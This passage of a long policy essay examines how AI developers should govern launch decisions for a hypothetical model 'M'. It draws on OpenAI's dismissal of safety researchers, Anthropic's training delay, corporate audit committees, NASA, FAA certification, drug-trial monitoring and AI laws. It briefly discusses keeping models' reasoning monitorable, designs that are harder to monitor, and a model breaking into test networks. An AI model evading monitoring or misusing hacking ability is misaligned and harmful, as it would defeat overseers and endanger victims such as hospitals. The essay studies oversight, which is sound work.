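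The announcement came as Anthropic faced growing criticism from the AI safety community (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Amodei had promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. One critic, Zvi Mowshowitz, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out, or why it would then stop. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution."

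His own delay is among the best evidence that a chief executive can put safety ahead of a schedule without an incident forcing him to. But it also illustrates the problem, because it depended on the people who happened to be in charge, and they could have started training in November without breaking a published promise.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They responded with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. They warned that the way OpenAI had handled their dismissals was making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

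Each of the three worked on evidence that a safety committee might want to see. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang helped lead the program that writes safety cases. Balesni had also worked on the METR investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models "monitorable", meaning that people can read a model's reasoning and spot harmful plans.

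Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then walked him out of the building. He later learned that OpenAI had also fired Balesni and Wang. He said the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and that he got no details and nothing in writing. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

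The letter also describes the other two cases. Balesni says directors and senior executives knew about his work with other companies, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she says IT failed to remove it when she asked. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that are harder to monitor.

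OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders said an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They also said the company does not fire people for raising concerns and was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that OpenAI did not publish the findings.

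Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. An AI developer has to keep some secrets, and OpenAI was facing criticism at the time for guarding its secrets badly. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't publish without exposing private or technical information. But a vague accusation about confidentiality would be a convenient way to remove a troublesome researcher, and the researchers can't rebut a finding they haven't seen.

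The dismissals matter for oversight even if OpenAI was right about all three. Management both investigated the researchers and decided to dismiss them. The SSC can halt a release, but that power does not obviously extend to personnel decisions. If M's head of testing saw three colleagues lose their jobs after working closely with outside investigators, she might stop answering the investigators' questions, leaving the committee unaware of what it had missed.

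The researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organizations. This would help both sides, because a company can enforce a written rule more fairly than an unwritten one. M's developer could also require its safety committee to review the dismissal of anyone who gives the committee evidence. Managers could still suspend the person's access immediately, and the committee would then have two weeks to read the investigation and object. Some employees might use the process to keep a job they deserved to lose, but they would have to persuade directors who had seen the evidence against them.

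### Whether culture matters more than rules

At about the same time, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports on twelve major launches. In his resignation essay, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, he argues that the companies' problems go deeper than particular rules or laws and that "we need to talk about culture."

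Robinson wants AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience making aircraft or reactors safe. He also thinks companies need new science before they build much more capable models, because nobody yet knows how to make sure a model behaves safely when people aren't watching.

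Robinson's argument carries some weight because he wrote many of the rules he now considers insufficient. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, agreed that safety practices from other fields were not well enough established in AI. Mowshowitz thinks rules can't work without a culture that respects their purpose, because people determined to get around a rule will always manage it. But he doubts that even the culture Robinson wants would be enough for systems much more intelligent than people.

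Part of the dispute is over "iterative deployment", OpenAI's long-defended practice of releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them. Miles Brundage, who helped spread the idea, now regrets doing so because he thinks it gave companies an excuse to be sloppy and release products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the approach had been a huge success, and that if AI has become too dangerous to develop much further, people will have learned that through iterative deployment. Both could be right about different launches, because a careful release makes sense for finding flaws that only real users can reveal, not flaws that testers have already found.

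The main weakness in Robinson's argument is that culture depends partly on who holds power. Executives decide whether to hire people from aviation, how much computing power the safety teams get, and whether a warning changes the schedule. The two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives before the Hugging Face attack behaved as people in a good safety culture should, but the executives decided to go ahead with the tests anyway.

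A safety committee's power also depends on company culture. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had the votes to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last, because nearly all the staff wanted him back. A committee that ordered a long delay to M might face the same kind of revolt, especially from employees whose shares would lose value. The delay would be more likely to hold if those employees already expected some models to be late and the committee could explain in detail why M was one of them.

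## Evidence from company boards, banks, spaceflight, aviation and drug trials

Too few AI developers have safety committees, and they publish too little, for anyone to compare the committees' designs statistically. There is far more data on ordinary companies, where researchers know most about the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts. Its work resembles a safety committee's because its members check figures produced by executives, who usually want those figures to look good.

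### Independent audit committees

Outsiders rarely catch managers distorting profits, so accounting researchers estimate how often it happens. A company's reported profit differs from its cash flow, for instance when it counts a sale before the customer pays. Researchers use the company's sales growth and its buildings and equipment to predict this difference. They treat the part they can't predict, called abnormal accruals, as a possible sign of manipulation.

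In *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management* (2002), the accounting scholar April Klein found that companies with more independent audit committees had smaller abnormal accruals, and that abnormal accruals rose a lot when independence fell. An earlier draft (Klein, 2000) used 687 observations of large US companies from 1992 and 1993. There, the difference appeared only between committees with and without a majority of independent directors, and full independence had no detectable further advantage. One of the draft's estimates implies that abnormal accruals were about a third smaller at companies whose committees had an independent majority.

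Klein's data can't support the conclusion that M's developer could safely give executives a minority of its committee's seats, because hardly any of the audit committees had executives on them. Current employees held 1.4% of the seats, and former employees, relatives of the chief executive and business partners held 19%. The study is therefore more informative about a director who is also a customer than about a chief executive who votes on her own launch.

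Klein also found that abnormal accruals were larger at companies where the chief executive sat on the committee that sets executives' pay, or where no such committee existed. A chief executive on that committee might manipulate profits to raise her own pay, or her seat might just be a symptom of a board that is too friendly. The relationship lost its statistical significance once Klein accounted for how many shares the chief executive owned, so share ownership may explain more than the committee seat does.

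In 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required listed companies to have fully independent audit committees. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the legal scholar Roberta Romano argued that Congress had ignored the research. Of the sixteen studies she collected, ten found no benefit from full independence, one had inconsistent results, and five found a benefit, though she judged three of those unreliable. A few studies found that having a financial expert on the committee mattered more than making every member independent.

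Romano wanted to make the rule optional. Counting studies is a rough way to settle the question. Frauds are rare, so a small study can easily miss a real effect. Romano pointed out the opposite danger, that some positive results occur by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, sixteen tests of a useless rule would produce just under one significant result on average.

The larger problem is that most of these studies measure only correlation. Well-run companies may both keep honest accounts and choose independent directors, so forcing a badly run company to appoint independent directors might not make its accounts more honest.

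A rule that forces some companies to change while others already comply offers a better test. US stock exchanges introduced one in December 1999, requiring audit committees to have at least three members, all of them independent. In *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes on Audit Committee Composition Benefit Investors?*, Kim and Klein (2017) studied 1,122 companies. They checked whether share prices moved on the days when news of the rule emerged, and whether the accounts of companies that had to change improved more than those of companies that didn't. They found no benefit on either measure. Klein's later work, which had a stronger design, therefore doesn't support the strict rule that many people had defended with findings like her earlier ones.

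The 1999 rule also allowed a company to keep one non-independent director in exceptional circumstances. About 2% of the companies did so, including Apple and Costco, citing the person's experience and expertise. Leaving these companies out of the analysis didn't change the results.

Kim and Klein tested only the last step, because large listed companies already needed a majority of independent members before 1999. They also measured benefits to investors, so a safety committee that delayed M to protect hospitals might do its job well and still show no benefit in a study of share prices.

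### When outside directors lack information

Theories of how boards work predict that outsiders help less when they can't easily learn what insiders know. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas tested this in *When are outside directors effective?* (2010), using the rules that followed Enron, which forced many companies to add outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and got worse where they couldn't.

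A draft of the study, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), covers 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005, about a third of which did not meet the new rules in 2000. The economists measured how hard a company was to understand by how many stock analysts followed it, how accurate the analysts' profit forecasts were, and how much those forecasts differed.

The draft estimates that a typical increase (one standard deviation) in the share of outside directors raised annual profit by 1.6 cents per dollar of assets at companies that were easy to understand, and lowered it by 2.2 cents at those that were hard to understand. The average effect was close to zero. Earlier researchers may have found no effect because they mixed companies that gained from outsiders with companies that lost. The published estimates may differ from the draft's.

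This design comes closer to identifying a cause than a simple comparison of boards, because the companies did not choose when the law would change. But they had chosen their earlier boards, and Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate governance responses to director rule changes*, warn that the affected companies probably had characteristics that led them to make those choices. If those characteristics also affected later profits, part of the measured effect was not caused by the directors.

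Some companies may also have complied in name only. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* mostly supports the view that boards already suited their companies before the new rules, but it also finds that some companies reclassified directors, which its author considers partly window dressing. M's developer could do the same by calling a former adviser independent.

AI developers are among the hardest companies for outsiders to understand, and few analysts, if any, forecast how often M's filters will fail. Applied directly, the 2010 finding would count against giving outsiders control. But the economists measured profits and market value rather than safety, so their finding is better evidence about whether outsiders understand a company than about whose interests they protect.

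Armstrong, Core and Guay, in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, concluded that companies can change how open they are to suit the kind of board they have. If so, M's developer could appoint outsiders and spend money on explaining M to them, rather than having to choose between ignorant outsiders and biased insiders.

Moving work to independent committees has a drawback that counting outsiders doesn't reveal. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* points out that directors who spend more of their time in meetings without managers may have fewer chances to question them. Outside directors may also quit when companies most need them. *The Dark Side of Outside Directors*, by René Stulz and two colleagues, concluded that this drawback of independence is economically significant. A director of M's developer who cares about her reputation might resign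 in May rather than fight over the filters.

Paying outsiders in stock options can give them the same temptations executives have. The University of Michigan's *Faith in independent directors misplaced* (2017) reports research finding that both executives and outside directors were still manipulating the timing of their option grants fifteen years after Sarbanes-Oxley. The researchers also noted that shareholder lawsuits had not declined, but this is weak evidence, since nobody knows how many there would have been without the law. The option grants are more troubling, because directors who passed the legal test of independence were profiting from the practice they were supposed to prevent.

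### The standing of risk officers in banks

A bank's chief risk officer is an insider who measures the risks in its loans and trades and has to restrain colleagues whose bonuses may depend on taking more risk. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether banks that gave this officer more power took fewer extreme risks. They studied 72 large US banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007.

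They scored each group on six features:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They combined the six into one index and compared it with each bank's "tail risk", its average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%.

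Banks that scored higher on the index before the 2008 financial crisis did better during it. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with about 11% lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, it was associated with a reduction in tail risk of between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. A 13% reduction would shrink a 4.7% loss on a bad day to about 4.1%. That is a modest improvement on an ordinary bad day, but it may matter more in a crisis.

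A cautious bank may appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans, so the officer may not be the reason the bank avoids them. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any culture that stays constant. A bank could still become more cautious and strengthen its risk office in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests, which suggest such changes can't explain the whole result, but they acknowledge the two explanations are very hard to separate.

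They also looked at what banks did after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Banks in general strengthened their risk offices after 1999, but those that had suffered most in 1998 did not strengthen theirs more than the others, and their scores remained lower in the following years. This is a reason to doubt a company's promise that an accident has taught it to be careful.

For AI developers, the study supports giving a safety officer high rank, good pay and an expert committee to report to. It doesn't support giving the head of product a vote, because a risk officer's job is to restrain the people who sell. The index combines the officer's standing with the quality of the board committee, so a developer can't tell from it which to improve first.

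M's safety officer would have a harder job than her counterpart at a bank because she would have much less data. Banks have recorded loan defaults for generations, and even they misjudged mortgages before 2008. The safety officer would have results from only twenty practice networks. If M broke into seven of them, its true success rate on similar networks could plausibly be from 15% to 59%, even before she accounted for the three hints.

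### Who holds each power in three safety-critical fields

Statistical studies provide little evidence about who should do which part of a safety decision. Spaceflight, aviation and medicine have each withheld some powers from the people responsible for meeting schedules, but in different ways.

| Power | NASA's crewed spaceflight | US aircraft certification | Drug trials with a monitoring committee |
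|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting rules | Technical offices outside the program | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The sponsor drafts them; regulators and ethics boards review them |
| Judging the evidence | Engineers and safety staff with separate funding | Often company employees acting for the FAA | Independent experts judge the interim results |
| Deciding | Program managers, with the technical staff's agreement | The FAA certifies the design | The sponsor |
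| Overriding | Senior NASA leaders, up to the administrator | The FAA can ground the aircraft | Regulators and ethics boards can stop the trial |

### NASA's technical authority

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

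The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, blamed NASA's organization as well as the foam. The shuttle program's managers were responsible for cost and schedule, and they could waive technical requirements. Foam had fallen off on earlier flights, which violated the design rules, but managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. They were under pressure to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and NASA had given them a screensaver that counted down to the date.

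The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA's version gives this authority to engineering, safety and medical staff outside the chain of command that runs a program. According to NASA's requirements for managing spaceflight programs, a decision to accept a safety risk works roughly as follows:

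1. The program finds that it can't meet a requirement, or that some danger remains after it has done so.
2. The technical authorities decide whether the risk is acceptable on technical grounds.
3. If the risk is to people, those who would bear it, or their representatives, must consent.
4. The program's manager formally accepts the risk.
5. Anyone who disagrees can take a formal dissent up the chain of command, as far as NASA's administrator if necessary.

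NASA has therefore taken the rules and the technical judgment away from the program, but the program still decides whether to go ahead, and an executive has the last word. Before a shuttle launch in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against flying because foam might still come loose. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing in part that a delay would create more schedule pressure later. The shuttle returned safely. The two officials had not appealed, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

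Supporters of technical authority can say that the two officials at least objected openly and on the record, and that Griffin heard their objections before he decided. The managers who turned down requests for pictures of Columbia's wing had never faced such a formal objection. But one safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right to overrule the officials.

The shuttle's later record can't prove that the reform worked either. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without a fatal accident. It had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 68% chance of completing 22 flights without losing a crew.

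M's developer could copy much of this arrangement. It could pay its testers from a budget that the head of product doesn't control, and let the testers alone decide whether an attack that needed a hint counts as a success. The chief executive would still decide whether to launch, but she would need the testers' agreement to go ahead.

It would work less well than at NASA for two reasons. NASA can draw on thousands of engineers outside any one program, while M's developer may have only a dozen people who understand the hacking tests, all of whom helped build the filters. Also, M might disable a hospital's computers, and the patients, unlike astronauts, can't consent to the risk and have nobody at the company to represent them.

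### Company employees who certify aircraft

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so US law lets it delegate some of the work to employees of the manufacturer. The FAA sets the safety standards and agrees with the company on a plan for showing that the design meets them. It then decides which parts of the design to check itself and which to delegate. Company employees review the tests and calculations for the delegated parts and decide on the FAA's behalf whether the design complies, but the FAA issues the certificate.

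The company pays these employees and decides on their promotions, but the law expects them to judge its work as the regulator would. The FAA used to appoint many of them individually and deal with them directly. Since 2009, Boeing has had authority to run its own certification organization, which appointed them and reported to the FAA on their behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than fifty staff.

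Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know by how much. The FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after most other countries had done so.

An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that it had found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA during work on the MAX. In its final report of September 2020, the US House of Representatives' transportation committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the employees who answered, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

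The committee also found that important facts had not reached the FAA. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. The FAA did not know about this, although some of the Boeing employees who represented it did. The committee also blamed the FAA because its managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor in two disputes with the company.

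A committee of experts appointed by the US transportation secretary defended delegation, concluding in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and had contributed to aviation's safety record. The two conclusions are compatible. Airliners were very safe over the decades in which manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work, so the practice can't be hopeless. Pressure on those employees may do the most harm when a design contains something new that only the company understands well.

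Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer selects, and the law forbids supervisors to interfere with their work. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing managers still had opportunities to retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who goes on unpaid leave. In 2021, a Delaware court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against Boeing's directors over their oversight.

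In aircraft certification, an outside body adopts the rules, makes the final decision and can reverse it, but the company's own employees do much of the judging. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also judge their employer's product, but no regulator approves each member, keeps the hardest judgments for itself or issues a certificate that a model needs before release.

The MAX case also suggests that M's new or disputed dangers would need outside judgment most. A company employee can reliably check a familiar component against a standard that engineers have refined for decades. No such standard exists for a model's ability to break into networks, so whoever judges M is partly inventing the test. An AI developer that copied aviation would need to keep routine checks inside the company and send new or disputed dangers to outside reviewers. The FAA's early understanding of MCAS was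 out of date by the time it mattered, so the developer would also need to repeat the outside review whenever M's abilities changed.

### Data monitoring committees in drug trials

A large drug trial may last for years, and its sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, wants to see results early. Patients have a more urgent interest in those results, because the drug may be killing some of them. An independent data monitoring committee reviews the results during the trial and keeps them from the sponsor.

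The FDA, the US drug regulator, described the usual procedure in guidance from 2006. Before the trial begins, the sponsor writes a protocol and a charter that set out when the trial's monitoring committee will meet and what kinds of results might justify stopping. The members are mostly doctors, with at least one statistician, and should have no serious financial stake in the outcome. During the trial, a separate statistician prepares figures comparing patients who received the drug with those who didn't.

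Meetings usually begin with an open session, in which the sponsor's staff discuss matters such as how many patients have joined. The staff then leave, and the members study the comparison in private. The committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, normally without revealing the figures. The sponsor usually makes the final decision. US rules require such a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who can't give consent, but sponsors often use one when a trial could affect survival.

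The committee has to follow strict statistical rules because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Suppose a drug has no effect and the members look at the data five times. If they stopped whenever a result passed the usual 5% test, they would wrongly conclude that the drug made a difference in about 14% of trials. One common rule, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, therefore requires the strongest evidence at the start. At the first of five looks, a result passes only if chance would produce one at least as strong no more than about five times in a million. At the last look, the threshold is about 4%.

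AI developers could apply the same lesson even without a committee. Suppose M's filters stop 94% of harmful requests on average, and the company requires them to stop at least 96 out of 100 in a test. The filters would pass a single test about 28% of the time. If engineers ran five tests with fresh requests and reported only the best result, the filters would pass about 80% of the time without having improved. A rule that fixed the number of tests in advance would prevent this.

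Drug companies sometimes follow costly advice at once. In 2006, Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a heart drug in which it had invested hundreds of millions of dollars, on about 15,000 patients. On November 30, its chief executive praised the drug to investors. Two days later, Pfizer stopped the trial on the monitoring committee's recommendation, because 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 of those not taking it. The chief executive had not seen these figures, so he could hardly have influenced the committee's view of them.

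A committee with no power to give orders can also object in other ways. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced results from a US trial of its Covid-19 vaccine. The monitoring board told the company and US government health agencies that it was worried the company had used outdated information. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the concern public, and within days AstraZeneca published a slightly lower estimate of how well the vaccine worked. The board's access to someone outside the company mattered more here than a formal veto would have. However, a government agency had helped fund the trial, and most AI developers' committees have no such partner.

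Interim results are judged more independently in drug trials than in spaceflight or aviation, but the sponsor still makes the decision. M's developer shows test results to its executives first. For a final safety test, a separate team could instead send the results to the committee before anyone in the product department sees them.

It couldn't hide every result from its engineers. Unlike a drug in a trial, a model keeps changing as engineers respond to its failures, and they can't repair filters without knowing which requests got through. Keeping results from them makes sense only once they have declared M finished.

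Measurement is a greater obstacle. Doctors can count deaths in each group and, because patients are assigned at random, attribute a difference to the drug. M's testers have to infer from practice networks what criminals might do with M next year. A monitoring committee can also draw on specialists and statisticians at universities, whereas many of the people who could judge M's hacking tests work for its developer or a rival.

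A drug company that ignores its monitoring committee still has to show the full results to a regulator before it can sell the drug. That review makes it less dangerous to leave the decision to stop a trial with the company. But if M's developer gave its committee only the power to advise, and the chief executive rejected the advice, the developer could release M to customers the same day.

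## Accountability to courts, regulators and outside auditors

No American regulator has to approve M before June 1. But if somebody gets around M's filters and shuts down a hospital's computers, shareholders may sue the directors for failing to supervise the company. Some governments also penalize developers for breaking safety rules the developers themselves published, and the companies have proposed new outside checks.

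### The directors' duty of oversight

Delaware courts trace the duty of oversight to a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had pleaded guilty to fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention. In Stone v. Ritter (2006), the state's supreme court said directors breach this duty if they make no attempt to set up such a system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore its warnings.

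Either way, shareholders must prove that the directors knew they weren't doing their job, so carelessness is not enough. The Caremark judge called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. The claim also belongs to the company, so shareholders usually have to show that at least half the board could not decide impartially whether to sue. Any money they win goes to the company, not to the hospital's patients.

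Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) made such claims somewhat easier to bring. In 2015, listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Blue Bell had safety manuals and government inspections, and its managers had received bad test results. But according to the shareholders' complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report problems to it. A lower court dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make their own effort to monitor it.

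In September 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes. No committee of Boeing's board had direct responsibility for aircraft safety, and managers decided when to tell the directors about it. The complaint also alleged that the board treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge assumed the allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and let the case against the directors continue. They settled two months later for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Blue Bell's case also settled, so the allegations in both cases were never tested at trial.

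To satisfy these rulings, M's directors should make a committee responsible for model safety, discuss the subject regularly, require managers to report serious problems, and follow up on warnings. The chief executive can sit on the committee. The twelve-page summary from M's managers would probably defeat a claim that the board had no reporting system, even if it left out the testers' three hints. Shareholders would have a better case if the directors had read that the filters often failed in Portuguese and approved the launch without asking questions.

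Courts have also been reluctant to apply the duty to dangers that don't involve breaking the law. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into customers' networks. The directors had heard little about cybersecurity before the attack, but the complaint did not show that they had knowingly let the company break a law. A suit over M could fail for the same reason if its safety framework were only a voluntary policy. California now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so directors who knowingly let managers ignore one might be allowing the company to break the law.

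### Officers and public benefit corporations

The duty also applies to executives without a board seat. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers must report serious problems they find, usually within their own area of work. The chief executive's area is the whole company. If M's head of security learned that the filters had failed and told nobody, he could breach the duty even if he had no role in the launch decision. So executives kept off a safety committee are still legally responsible for telling it what they know.

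Directors of a public benefit corporation owe the same duty of oversight, and they must also balance profit against the public benefit. But under Delaware law, shareholders can sue over that balance only if they own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on the day it announced its training delay, according to WPXI, so a lawsuit would have required about 18,800 shares. OpenAI is not listed, and 2% of it was worth roughly $15 billion in September, judging by the value of the Foundation's stake. People whom a model harms cannot sue on this ground unless they own enough shares.

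State attorneys general can fill part of this gap at OpenAI, because California can go to court over the 2025 memorandum. Not For Private Gain argues that the memorandum's safety commitments cover decisions like those that preceded the Hugging Face attack, such as how to test an unreleased model and whether to supervise it. Anthropic has no comparable agreement with a state, so shareholders and general regulation matter more there.

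### What the laws and the EU code require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, describe the internal governance practices that ensure they carry it out, and explain how they review risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model. M's developer could apparently comply by writing that its chief executive decides alone, as long as that was true. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

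The law's whistleblower rules do more to limit executives' control. Employees who work on catastrophic risk must have an anonymous way to report dangers, and the company must share those reports at least every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. M's head of testing could therefore get a complaint about the chief executive to the board without going through the chief executive's office, though perhaps not before June 1.

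New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's approach, so it also relies on disclosure and doesn't specify who sits on a safety body. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois' SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028. An audit can show whether a developer followed its safety rules, but the developer's executives may still have written those rules.

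The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules on who does what. Its safety chapter presumes that a company has divided responsibility properly if it does the following:

- A committee of the board in its supervisory role, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or product, are responsible for managing it.
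- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors that work. This person must not also run research or product development.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether the whole system works, with outside help as appropriate.

This is close to the Three Lines Model, with a board committee above it. M's head of product would be responsible for M's risks but could not also be the executive who monitors them. OpenAI's vice president Amelia Glaese, who runs both research and safety, would not fit the monitoring role either. The code is less clear about the top level, because the board of an American company both supervises and includes executives. The code does not expressly bar a chief executive who is a director from joining the oversight committee.

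Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the act up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is a much bigger threat to a large company than California's penalty.

| Text | What it requires inside the company | Does it require independence from executives? |
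|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that describes internal governance | No, it requires disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar disclosure, with faster incident reports | No, it requires disclosure |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Outside audits from 2028 | For the audit, not for the launch decision |
| EU code of practice | Separate people to oversee, manage, monitor and check risk | Partly; the monitoring executive can't run research or product development |

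### Who chooses the auditor

An outside auditor may still go easy on a company that can replace it. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For a random group of factories, the experiment instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

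Smoke from a factory is easier to measure than M's hacking ability, but the incentives are similar. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes federal law that would require developers to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one. Assignment matters more than the ban on financial ties, because an evaluator with no shares in M's developer may still want next year's contract.

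President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. If M's chief executive were a director, she could join the board committee unless her company chose to exclude her.

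Events after the signing had more to do with competition with China and antitrust than with board committees. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes how Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), attended the signing and revealed an investigation of several signatories the next morning. Days later, Trump appointed Ferguson to a new Super Intelligence Force, which manages the government's relationship with the same companies. The accord allows the companies to meet regularly to set safety standards, which looks like informal permission for something antitrust law might forbid. Austin points out that the administration could withdraw that permission if the companies agreed to slow down. A company might then hesitate to join its rivals in delaying M, even if all of them thought a delay was wise.

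### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge its training methods as well as its finished models. International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that this access would include desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as Anthropic's internal risk staff. Altman said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access.

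Evaluators like these could solve the problem of M's twelve-page summary by reading the test logs, noticing the three hints, and telling the outside directors before they voted. An auditor who arrives a year later can only record that the summary was misleading.

The companies had partly kept the pledge by the end of November. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and METR's review of the company's internal data gave outsiders more than a prepared summary. But Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, thinks the labs have given evaluators useful access but not the full access they promised. He thinks this is mainly because protecting trade secrets makes full access expensive and inconvenient.

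That reason is understandable, but it leaves the company to decide what its evaluators can't see. M's developer might withhold a new training method to keep it from rivals, and that method might be the reason M is hard to monitor. It would be better for someone other than the company's managers, perhaps the chair of the safety committee, to settle disputes about access.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Those supervisors work for a public authority that can order the bank to change, but the AI evaluators depend on a company's invitation. The evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, METR's main technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, may have made such employees harder to find at OpenAI, whatever the reason for the dismissal.

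### A standards body run by the companies

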